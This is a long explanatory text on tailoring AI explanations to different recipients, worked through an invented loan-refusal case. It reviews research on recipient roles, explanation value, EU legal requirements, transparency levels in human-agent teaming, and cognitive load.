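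For some purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a reader who can verify each line of a proof can accept it even if the model found the result in some other way and wrote the proof afterwards.

Whether a stated reason actually decided the case matters a great deal when someone wants to know how the system will treat other cases. Suppose a model screens job applications, rejects one from a 58-year-old, and writes that the applicant lacks a required certificate. The reader checks the file and confirms that the certificate is missing. But the model may have accepted several younger applicants who lacked it too. If so, the stated reason is true but isn't what decided the case. To find out whether age did, someone would have to change the age on the application and run it again.

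## Recipients by role, knowledge and decision

Researchers have sorted the recipients of explanations by their role, by what they know, and by the question or decision they face. For example, an auditor could rerun a hiring system with a different age on the application. A rejected applicant couldn't do this, and may be more interested in whether getting a certificate would help next time.

A loan refusal with invented figures shows what each approach contributes. Ana applies for a loan, and the lender's system estimates the chance that she will default. It starts at 5 percent and adds 5 points for a missed payment in the past year, 3 because her debt payments take more than 40 percent of her income, and 1 because she has been in her job for less than a year. The total is 14 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. But Ana never missed a payment, and the record belongs to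 another customer with the same name.

### Six roles in one refusal

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to a system. The table applies them to Ana's loan.

| Role | In Ana's case | An explanation for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The developers | "The missed payment added 5 of the 14 points. The system matched it to the applicant by name alone. These other refusals also depended on a name match." |
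| Operator | The branch employee who enters the application | "The system found one missed payment. Check the customer number on it before you continue." |
| Executor | The credit manager who decides how to use the estimates | "Without the missed payment, the estimate would be 9 percent and the loan would pass." |
| Decision-subject | Ana | "We refused the loan mainly because our records show that you missed a payment in March. If this is wrong, send us your statement for that month." |
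| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the system | "We used your repayments from 2019 to 2023. If we delete them, the estimates will stay the same until we retrain the system." |
| Examiner | A regulator, auditor or ombudsman | "These are the inputs, the version of the system and the explanation from the day of the decision, with refusal rates by age group." |

The list helps designers notice people they might forget, such as past borrowers, who may not know that the lender used their records. It also shows where interests conflict. Ana would benefit from knowing every threshold, but the lender may worry that applicants will game them, for example by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month.

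Examiners are the only recipients who need an explanation to match an earlier one. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an explanation produced for an investigation should be identical to the one from the time of the decision. The lender must therefore store its explanations or be able to recreate them, which can be expensive if the system keeps learning.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) groups people by motive instead. Developers want to test and repair a system, theorists want to understand how such systems work, ethicists want fairness and accountability, and users want to know whether to act on the output. Developers and theorists mostly ask whether the system is built correctly, while users and ethicists mostly ask whether it does the right thing.

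Preece and colleagues also suggest that one explanation could serve all four groups if it had linked layers. For Ana, the bottom layer would record how the system calculated 14 percent. The middle layer would give the reasons in terms that the lender's staff use. The top layer would compare her result with the lender's policies, for example by showing that a different age would have left the estimate unchanged. The links would make it harder for the lender to tell Ana one thing and the regulator another. Preece and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a system that recognises gorillas in wildlife photographs, but they don't test it on people.

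Organisations have often provided explanations to only one of these groups. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews, found that the main users of explanations of single predictions were engineers and data scientists checking a model before release. People affected by the model's decisions rarely saw these explanations.

### When a doctor becomes a patient

Role alone does not determine what explanation a person needs. If a cardiologist who has used a treatment-recommendation system for years develops heart disease, she becomes a patient, but she may need a different explanation from the one the hospital gives other patients.

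That would suit her badly, because she still has the knowledge she had before she fell ill. She can read the measurement, so she doesn't need to be told that her heart is "pumping less blood than it should". She may also know from experience that the system's recommendations are poor for patients with kidney problems.

Her decision has changed, though. She used to ask whether a recommendation fitted the evidence, but as a patient she also has to ask whether a longer life is worth the side effects. Two patients with identical test results can reasonably answer that differently. An explanation written for the treating doctor might cover the evidence well but leave out what it would be like to live with the treatment.

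Her role still affects what she may see. The treating doctor might be able to open the records of similar patients, while she probably can't. Tomsett and colleagues propose using roles this way, for example to withhold explanations that would reveal other people's data.

Even the role is hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor in a medical case, since the doctor is responsible for the recommendation but the patient usually decides whether to accept it. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that doctors and patients can both count as executors, yet their medical knowledge differs so much that they need different explanations.

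### What the recipient knows

A common alternative is to sort people by expertise. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) describes a scheme by Mohseni and colleagues that distinguishes AI novices, data experts and AI experts. Ana would be a novice, and so would the credit manager if he had never studied machine learning. But he understands lending, which she doesn't, and he lacks her knowledge of her own payment history.

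Suresh and colleagues replace the scale with a grid. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (here, lending), or the wider setting in which people use the system. The credit manager has formal and instrumental knowledge of lending. Ana has personal knowledge of one fact in her file, so she is the only person in the table who can tell immediately that the record of a missed payment is wrong.

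Ana only needs to know what happened to her. Unlike the people who checked the Tug of War agent's predictions, she doesn't need to know any rules.

The wider setting is the most debatable part of the grid. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it leaves out social causes such as redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A regulator investigating refusals by postcode needs that history. Ana might find it informative too, but she wouldn't learn from it that she should check the March payment, and a letter that covered everything could make the one line she needs hard to find.

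Separating knowledge from needs also stops designers from assuming that only certain people want certain things. Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives:

- debugging or improving a model
- complying with rules
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to somebody else
- finding out how one's data is used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

Ana could contest the decision herself, or a lawyer or campaigner could do it for her. Her complaint could also help developers debug the system by leading them to discover that it matches records by name.

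Knowledge of the particular system should be considered separately because it grows with use. A designer interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) said that as people come to trust a system, their questions go "from broad to ultra-specific". On the first day, the credit manager may want to know where the data came from and how often the estimates are right. After 500 applications, he may want to know only why two similar applicants got different results.

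One person can also need different explanations for different tasks. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, surveyed 40 German dairy farmers about a hypothetical system that gave advice on feeding, breeding and animal health. For each subject, the farmers chose one of five levels of detail for the explanation. The researchers then sorted the farmers into five groups. One group, a quarter of the farmers, wanted moderately detailed explanations of breeding and health but none of feeding, where they trusted their own judgement.

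Following that preference could hide errors from the people most able to notice them. A farmer who knows feeding well may need no help with it but still be the best person to notice that the system has confused two kinds of feed. The survey measured what farmers wanted, not what helped them make decisions, so we can't tell from it how often this would matter.

Recipients also need to understand the individual terms in an explanation. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that attributes a refusal to the applicant's "income" and "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. The researchers used 1,440 participants to develop questionnaires that measure whether a given group thinks it understands each input and why a system would use it.

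Developers are meant to use the ratings before training, so that the system relies on inputs people understand. This is better than removing confusing terms from the explanation afterwards, because if the lender kept "character" in the calculation but left it out of the letter, the letter would be easier to read but less faithful. However, the questionnaires measure perceived understanding, and someone can feel sure they know what "debt ratio" means and be wrong.

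### The question the recipient asks

Ana and the credit manager may both ask why the system refused the loan. Ana may also ask how to get it approved, which needs a different calculation. Lim and Dey developed a list of questions like these for systems that respond to their surroundings, such as phones that detect what their owner is doing. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies the list to machine learning.

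| Ana's question | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you use? | Inputs | Your income, debt payments, payment record and time in your job |
| What did the system conclude? | Output | A 14 percent chance of default |
| Why did you refuse me? | Why | The estimate is above our limit of 10 percent. The missed payment added the most. |
| Why didn't you approve me? | Why not | Without the missed payment, the estimate would have been 9 percent. |
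| What if I had been in my job for two years? | What if | The estimate would have been 13 percent, and we would still have refused. |
| How could I get approval if the payment record is right? | How to | Bring your debt payments to 40 percent of your income or less, and complete a year in your job. The estimate would then be 10 percent. |

The most common kind of explanation, a ranking of the factors that contributed most, answers only some of these questions. It would show Ana that the missed payment mattered most, followed by her debts and her job. She might then pay off some debt and find that this lowers the estimate to 11 percent without changing the decision. A "how to" answer would have shown her that she needed both changes. But even that answer describes only the present system, which the lender may replace before she applies again.

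In early experiments, Lim and Dey found that "why" and "why not" explanations improved understanding and trust the most. In later studies, they found that people used different questions for the same purpose. To learn how a phone app would behave in a new situation, some asked "what if", while others put the phone in that situation and then asked "why". An interface that offers only the question its designer expects may therefore frustrate people who would seek the same answer with a different question.

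Liao and colleagues turned the idea into a question bank for designers, with nine categories. Three cover the data, the output and the system's performance, and a fourth covers how the system works overall. The other five are why, why not, what if, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. They linked each question about the system's reasoning to the explanation methods that can answer it.

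The question bank was tested in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who mentioned 170 questions that users ask. The bank's categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 were too specific to one product to count, such as a request to summarise an article, and the remaining 24 revealed gaps. The bank therefore covered about 84 percent of the 148 relevant questions. Designers remembered or imagined users asking these questions, which may differ from what users ask when nobody is there to interpret for them.

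The interviews also show why the same question can need different answers. A designer of a supply-chain tool explained that users need the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a small problem. A list of the most heavily weighted factors might not separate the causes users can influence from the ones they can't.

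Another designer, who worked on a tool for doctors, said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer had more success imitating how a doctor looks for evidence, by showing relevant published papers and their statements for and against a treatment. This evidence helps a doctor weigh a recommendation, but it may not accurately describe how the system produced the recommendation.

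A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), uses the question bank in a design process where users' questions determine the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. It demonstrates the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

### What an explanation is worth

A list of questions doesn't show which answers are worth giving. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. In its simplest form, the definition is:

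value of an explanation = expected payoff of the best decision with it − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Suppose the credit manager uses a system whose recommendations are right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a recommendation is worth 1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, and overriding it is worth 0. Without an explanation, accepting every recommendation is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, the same as overriding every one, so the best expected value is 0.

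Suppose an explanation exposes half of the errors and raises no false alarms. The manager can override the exposed errors, which are 10 percent of all recommendations, and accept the rest. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the explanation is worth 0.4 per decision.

This assumes that the manager recognises every error the explanation exposes. If he recognises only half of them, the gain falls to 0.2. If he also wrongly doubts and overrides a quarter of the right recommendations, he loses 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which cancels the gain. In Ana's case, he would see a missed payment and have no reason to doubt it, while Ana would recognise the error immediately from the same line.

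The value also depends on what is at stake, as the table shows for a manager who recognises every exposed error.

| Payoff for accepting a wrong recommendation | Best payoff without explanation | Best payoff with explanation | Value of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If errors do little harm, the manager can accept almost every recommendation without an explanation. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good, accepting even the recommendations that pass inspection has a negative expected value (0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.1), so he would override them all with or without the explanation. An explanation can therefore be useless in a high-stakes decision unless it helps him catch more of the errors.

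Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has all the system's inputs gains nothing from an explanation, because it is calculated from those inputs and the system's output and so adds no information. An explanation can only help people who don't have the inputs or can't extract everything useful from them. It could help Ana, who doesn't know which records the lender used, and the manager, if he has her whole file but no time to study it.

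This suggests checking how much people could gain before designing an explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, a task they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations.

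In another study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the explanations raised accuracy by more than 1 point, and one lowered it by 2. According to the reanalysis, most of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already captured. Researchers could have learned this beforehand by testing a few people without explanations.

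Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when people can verify the AI's answer. A warning that the system is often wrong about people who have recently changed jobs wouldn't tell the manager whether Ana will default, but it could improve his decisions by leading him to rely more on what he knows about her.

Somebody has to decide whose payoff counts in the formula. Explaining the refusal to Ana takes up the lender's staff time and may lead to a complaint, so the explanation could have negative value for the lender and high value for her. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the view, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to Zarsky, that people affected by a decision deserve an explanation out of respect for their autonomy. On that view, the lender would owe Ana an explanation even if nothing she did could change the result.

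### What the law and technical standards require

European law gives Ana a right to an explanation whether or not it benefits the lender. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

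The ruling interprets the right of access in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to the legal site datenrecht.ch, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must tell the person which of their data it used and how. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a "what if" answer.

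The letter to Ana in the table of roles would meet part of this standard. It names the decisive record and explains how to challenge it, but leaves out her debts, her job, and the fact that the estimate would have been 9 percent without the missed payment. A printout of all the system's calculations would contain more information but would probably be less useful to her.

A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's (MLex, 2025). This is a practical way to give recipients different information, because a judge can see details that the applicant can't.

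The EU's AI Act divides its requirements by role. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions and to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Under Article 86, people like Ana who are seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

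Under the Act as passed in 2024, Articles 13 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't directly postpone Article 86, although it depends on the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Lenders should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

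*Bridging the Transparency Gap* found that the categories in a draft of the Act resembled a research scheme of developers, users, deployers and affected parties. The resemblance can mislead because "user" in the draft meant the organisation using the system. In Ana's case that was the lender, but a designer who read "user" in the everyday sense might have thought of the branch employee or even Ana. The final text uses "deployer" instead.

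Voluntary standards also require explanations to suit their recipients. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI, including a "meaningful" principle that the intended recipients can understand the explanation. The other three concern providing an explanation, making it accurate, and recognising the system's limits. A simple letter that Ana understands could satisfy the "meaningful" principle but violate the one on accuracy, for example if it wrongly gave her income as the reason.

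IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, has separate requirements for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For users, one level of transparency requires the system to explain what it has just done (roughly, "why"), and a higher level requires it to explain what it would do in a situation the user describes (roughly, "what if"). Ana is hard to place in these groups because she doesn't operate the lender's system, but it affects her much more than it affects a bystander.

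*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formal documentation regulators and auditors need can conflict with the simplicity end users want. The lender can use separate documents, keeping a detailed record for the regulator and writing Ana a simple letter based on it. An auditor can then compare a sample of letters with the matching records.

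## How much to show and when

The lender's simple letter can leave out parts of its detailed record, or describe something simpler than what the system did. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these problems with two terms borrowed from logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. If the lender told Ana only that the missed payment added 5 points, the explanation would be sound but incomplete. If it told her that it refuses everyone who has missed a payment, the explanation would be unsound, because an applicant whose only problem was a missed payment would have an estimate of exactly 10 percent and get the loan.

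### Simplifying a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues built a system that recommends songs in two stages. It finds 15 listeners with similar tastes and collects artists they play. Then 100 decision trees vote on songs by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. Everyone saw a full list of the features the system could use, but the rest of the explanation came in four versions.

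| Version | Explanation of the song choice | What else it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the actual trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of both stages |
| Medium | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 listeners, confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the actual trees | 5 listeners |
| Complete but unsound | A rule based on one feature | All 15 listeners, confidence, the overview |

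The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. They expected the medium version to do best, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores came from the version that was both sound and complete. People with the two most complete versions also named more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 compared with 6.3). Each version had only four or five readers, so the study gives some reason to doubt that shorter is always better but doesn't establish how much detail is best.

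People who received the sound explanation, which showed the actual trees, expressed more than twice as many doubts and unanswered questions as the others (7.0 compared with 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the difficult page about the trees drew attention away from everything else. They also report that people who saw the trees looked at the overview about half as often as readers of the unsound version, but that comparison is hard to interpret because only one of the two groups who saw the trees received the overview.

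Too little soundness was also a problem. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all read the one-feature rule. One of them complained about loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". They were right to doubt the rule, but they also rated the explanation as incomplete when it was one of the two most complete. An oversimplified part can apparently discredit the accurate parts around it.

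Even with the full list of features, every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations to prevent such unsupported inferences.

If users don't think the full explanation is worth reading, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to give up soundness before completeness. Their participants thought the complete but unsound version was well worth the effort. This may be good advice for a music app, but it would be bad for finding faults. If the Tug of War display replaced the agent's predictions with simplified ones, the healing base might disappear from the screen. A full search tree would take hours to read, so it is better to show fewer predictions and keep each one exact.

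### Situation awareness and the three levels of transparency

Somebody supervising a moving vehicle has less time to read than somebody listening to music. The supervisor needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In 1995, the psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next. A fighter pilot, for example, sees three enemy aircraft, works out from their formation what they are trying to do, and judges whether they will attack.

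In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned these levels into the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which describes what an agent should display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains the model and reviews the early experiments. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs. Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. The table applies the levels to an invented case in which one person supervises an uncrewed boat searching for a missing kayaker.

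| Level | What the boat's display says | A problem the supervisor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | "Searching for a kayaker. At the harbour mouth with 60 percent of fuel. Next: the east bay." | A radio message has just placed the kayaker in the west bay |
| 2. Reasons | "The tide is running east and has probably carried the kayak that way." | The tide turned ten minutes ago |
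| 3. Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | "The search will take 50 minutes and leave 20 percent of fuel. Fog could reduce that to 5 percent." | The boat needs 10 percent to get home |

The levels don't have to appear together. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person with very little time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. With only those, the supervisor could stop the boat from running out of fuel but would be less likely to notice the mistake about the tide. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

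### Adding one level at a time

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels with participants who each played the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display for each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's wishes.

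The basic display showed the plan. The second display added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, and the third added uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara's account. The last column combines them, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
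|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People with the basic display did only slightly better than the 62.5 percent accuracy they would have had by accepting every recommendation. Showing reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but it raised how often they rejected bad ones by 14 points.

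These gains seemed to have no drawbacks, since people took no longer to decide and their workload didn't rise. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) defines workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

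The experiment doesn't show whether predicted outcomes help, because its fullest display added uncertainty but not predicted outcomes, though both belong to level 3. It also didn't test whether participants could notice a false reason or prediction, as people searching the Tug of War tree had to, because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could catch a bad plan by comparing the true reasons with a message they had received, much as Ana could compare the lender's record with her own memory.

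Other early experiments found that an extra detail could do harm. In one by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy while an agent advised them to change route. When the agent gave a reason, "Activity in area: Dense Fog", people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the age of the report, "Time of Report: 1 [h]", cancelled the improvement. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog might have lifted. Some people may have responded to that doubt by following the agent's advice, even though a careful operator would want to know the report's age.

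Selkowitz and colleagues tested the effects of adding predicted outcomes, and then uncertainty, to a display of a robot's reasons. People monitored a simulated robot travelling with a squad of soldiers, and the researchers paused the simulation to ask about the robot's status, reasons and likely results. Those who saw predicted outcomes answered questions about reasons and results better than those who saw only the robot's reasons. Those who saw uncertainty as well had no significant advantage over any other group. In another experiment by Wright's team, a chart of predicted resource use led people to choose routes that used more fuel than those chosen with reasons alone.

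### Whether the pattern holds

Bhaskara concluded from five studies that showing an agent's reasons usually improves decisions, but that adding information beyond those reasons has unpredictable effects. Only one of the five measured situation awareness and none measured mental models, so the studies couldn't show why the reasons helped.

Later studies, often using a task like Mercado's, have mostly found that giving reasons helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose a vehicle for 200 missions with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. The fuller display showed how conditions such as rain affected the agent's calculation and what that meant for each plan. With this display, people were more accurate and faster, and reported less workload. But the display added levels 2 and 3 together, so the experiment can't separate the effect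 of reasons from that of predicted outcomes.

In the same experiment, some students were told whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This had no overall benefit. When the agent was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. A general warning can make people more cautious without helping them identify the mistakes.

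Fuller displays can lead people to accept more wrong advice. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, two earlier studies found that more information made people more likely to agree with the agent. They became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. A 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that people with more information rejected wrong advice less often. People may check a recommendation less if the detail makes it look well researched.

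*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that a fuller display had the usual benefits, but that feedback designed to correct people's trust brought no further improvement. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more information improved the decisions of people who were good at controlling their attention but didn't help people who were less good at it. More information can therefore improve decisions on average even if some people don't benefit.

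*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. A fuller display improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

Attempts to combine the studies have produced different but compatible results. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi carried out a meta-analysis of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, but this doesn't show that the average effect is zero. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled their own team's experiments and found that fuller displays made people more accurate and faster, with less workload. Those experiments all used versions of one vehicle task, in which the display contains what people need to check the advice. That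 may not be true of other tasks.

Supervising a language-model agent is also very different from these tasks. The operator chooses between two plans in a few seconds, whereas an agent that browses the web may change its plan many times in an hour. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this open-endedness makes it harder for a person to project what will happen, and that shared awareness may not last. A level 3 statement about such an agent could be accurate when the user reads it and out of date two steps later. Their paper is theoretical, and it would take an experiment to show how often this matters.

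### Cognitive load and the expertise reversal effect

Cognitive load is the demand that information places on working memory, which can hold only a few unfamiliar items at a time. The idea comes from research on teaching. A badly arranged lesson can use up attention that students need for the subject, and an interface can use up its users' attention in the same way by making them look back and forth between a chart and its key.

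AI explanations increased workload in some of the studies Sanneman and colleagues cite, decreased it in others and made little difference in others still. One likely reason is that an explanation can save people work as well as create it. The fuller display in the vehicle task worked out how rain would affect each plan, so people didn't have to. The reward bars in the tank game, which people found more demanding than saliency maps, mainly gave them more to interpret.

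Sanneman and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much an explanation can simplify before it misleads. They consider explanations of a reward function, the rule that gives an agent its points. An explanation can group similar features together, and a method called the information bottleneck chooses the groups by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where X is the original features, Z is the groups and Y is the reward. The first term measures how much the groups reveal about the reward. The second measures how much detail about the features they retain, which is the explanation's complexity. A larger β puts more weight on simplicity.

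Suppose a robot crosses eight equally common kinds of terrain, which earn it 10, 10, 9, 9, 1, 1, 0 and 0 points.

| What the explanation distinguishes | Complexity | Average error in guessing the points |
|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 3 bits | 0 |
| Four groups with equal points | 2 bits | 0 |
| "Good" and "bad" terrain | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 4.5 points |

Reducing eight kinds to four loses nothing that matters for the reward. Reducing four to two introduces a small error that many users could accept, but the last step makes the explanation useless. In experiments on two simulated tasks, Sanneman and colleagues found that people reported a higher workload when explanations were more complex, and understood the reward features less well when explanations distorted the rewards more. A second measure, based on how the agent should behave, was related to distortion in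 only one task. The other task had more complicated pictures, so grouping isn't the only thing that matters.

The right amount of detail may also depend on what a person already knows. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps beginners makes more experienced people do worse, because they have to read it and reconcile it with what they know. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that beginning trainees studying electrical wiring diagrams learned better with explanations built into the diagram, while more experienced trainees learned better from the diagram alone.

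Evidence for expertise reversal in AI explanations is weak. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten experts use software that builds machine-learning models without programming. The experts were more critical of the explanations and more likely to find that they lacked detail. This is compatible with expertise reversal, because the theory predicts that experts will be hindered by detail they already know, and they can still want detail that is new to them. The study also measured satisfaction, not the quality of decisions.

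A proper test of expertise reversal would give both novices and experts a short and a long explanation and measure their decisions. For the boat, the long version might explain how tides carry a drifting kayak. The effect would be a reversal if novices rejected more bad plans with the long version than with the short one, while experienced sailors rejected fewer. If the sailors also improved, but less than the novices, that would show only that they needed the explanation less.

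### Summary first, with detail on request

MYCIN's WHY command let doctors ask for reasons when they wanted them, and many interfaces still work this way. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations shown either all at once or in stages. People who received the detail in stages took in considerably more content than people with summaries but reported about the same cognitive load. Showing the same detail all at once didn't consistently help people critique the training data better than a summary did. People found summaries comfortable, which could lead designers to offer nothing more detailed.

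Not every study found a benefit. Abarca and colleagues showed 20 participants three kinds of explanation, either one after another or together, and satisfaction didn't differ significantly (p = 0.38). A study that small could easily miss a difference.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested a display that let people choose whether to see more detail. People asked for the fuller display on 41 percent of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would be more serious. They were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Always showing the fuller display didn't improve accuracy in these two experiments either, so there may have been little to gain from choosing it.

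The main weakness of detail on request is that a user has to suspect a problem before looking for it. The aquarium family would have no reason to doubt a sensible summary. Including the agent's main assumptions in the summary would reduce the risk.

### Explaining when something unexpected happens

An agent can also explain itself only when events depart from its plan. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that predict the state each action should produce, compare it with what they observe, and explain any mismatch. The supervised boat might report, "I expected to reach the bay by now. The current is stronger than forecast."

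It makes sense to explain an unexpected event when it happens, because that is when people most want to know what is going on, but it is also a difficult time to read. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* notes that workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand what the system is doing. A short explanation at that point could lower the workload, but a long one could add to it.

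To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the boat makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them bad, and its alarm goes off for 16 of the bad decisions and 5 percent of the good ones. The supervisor reads 65 explanations instead of 1,000, but 49 of them concern decisions that were fine. After enough false alarms, people may stop reading. The alarm also misses four bad decisions, and the supervisor may assume they were fine because it didn't go off. Nor can an alarm catch a mistake that produces no surprise, such as the aquarium agent's assumption about residency, which would have led to exactly the prices the agent expected.

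### Selecting the moments that matter

When people review an agent's behaviour afterwards, an interface can choose which decisions to show them. One common measure of a decision's importance is

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

The Tug of War agent's decision hardly matters if it rates its 20 possible purchases between 85 and 88 percent, but could settle the game if the ratings run from 12 to 90 percent. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir used this spread in ratings in 2018 to select short clips of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, and people who watched the clips were better at telling which agent was stronger. The developers in Lam and colleagues' study used a similar cue to look for flaws.

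The drawback is that the agent's own values determine what people see. If the agent wrongly predicts that a dangerous position is safe whatever it does, the gap will be small and the interface will skip that decision. The selected moments are also unusual by design, so Pat, the test pilot, couldn't use them to estimate how often the aircraft goes wrong. Adding a random sample of ordinary decisions would help with both problems, but viewing would take longer.

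### Making people commit to a judgement first

An interface can ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's. This gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look at the explanation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design with 199 people, along with two others that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Compared with simply showing an explanation, the three designs as a group reduced overreliance on the AI. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Because the main comparison combined the three designs, it doesn't show how much answering first contributed.

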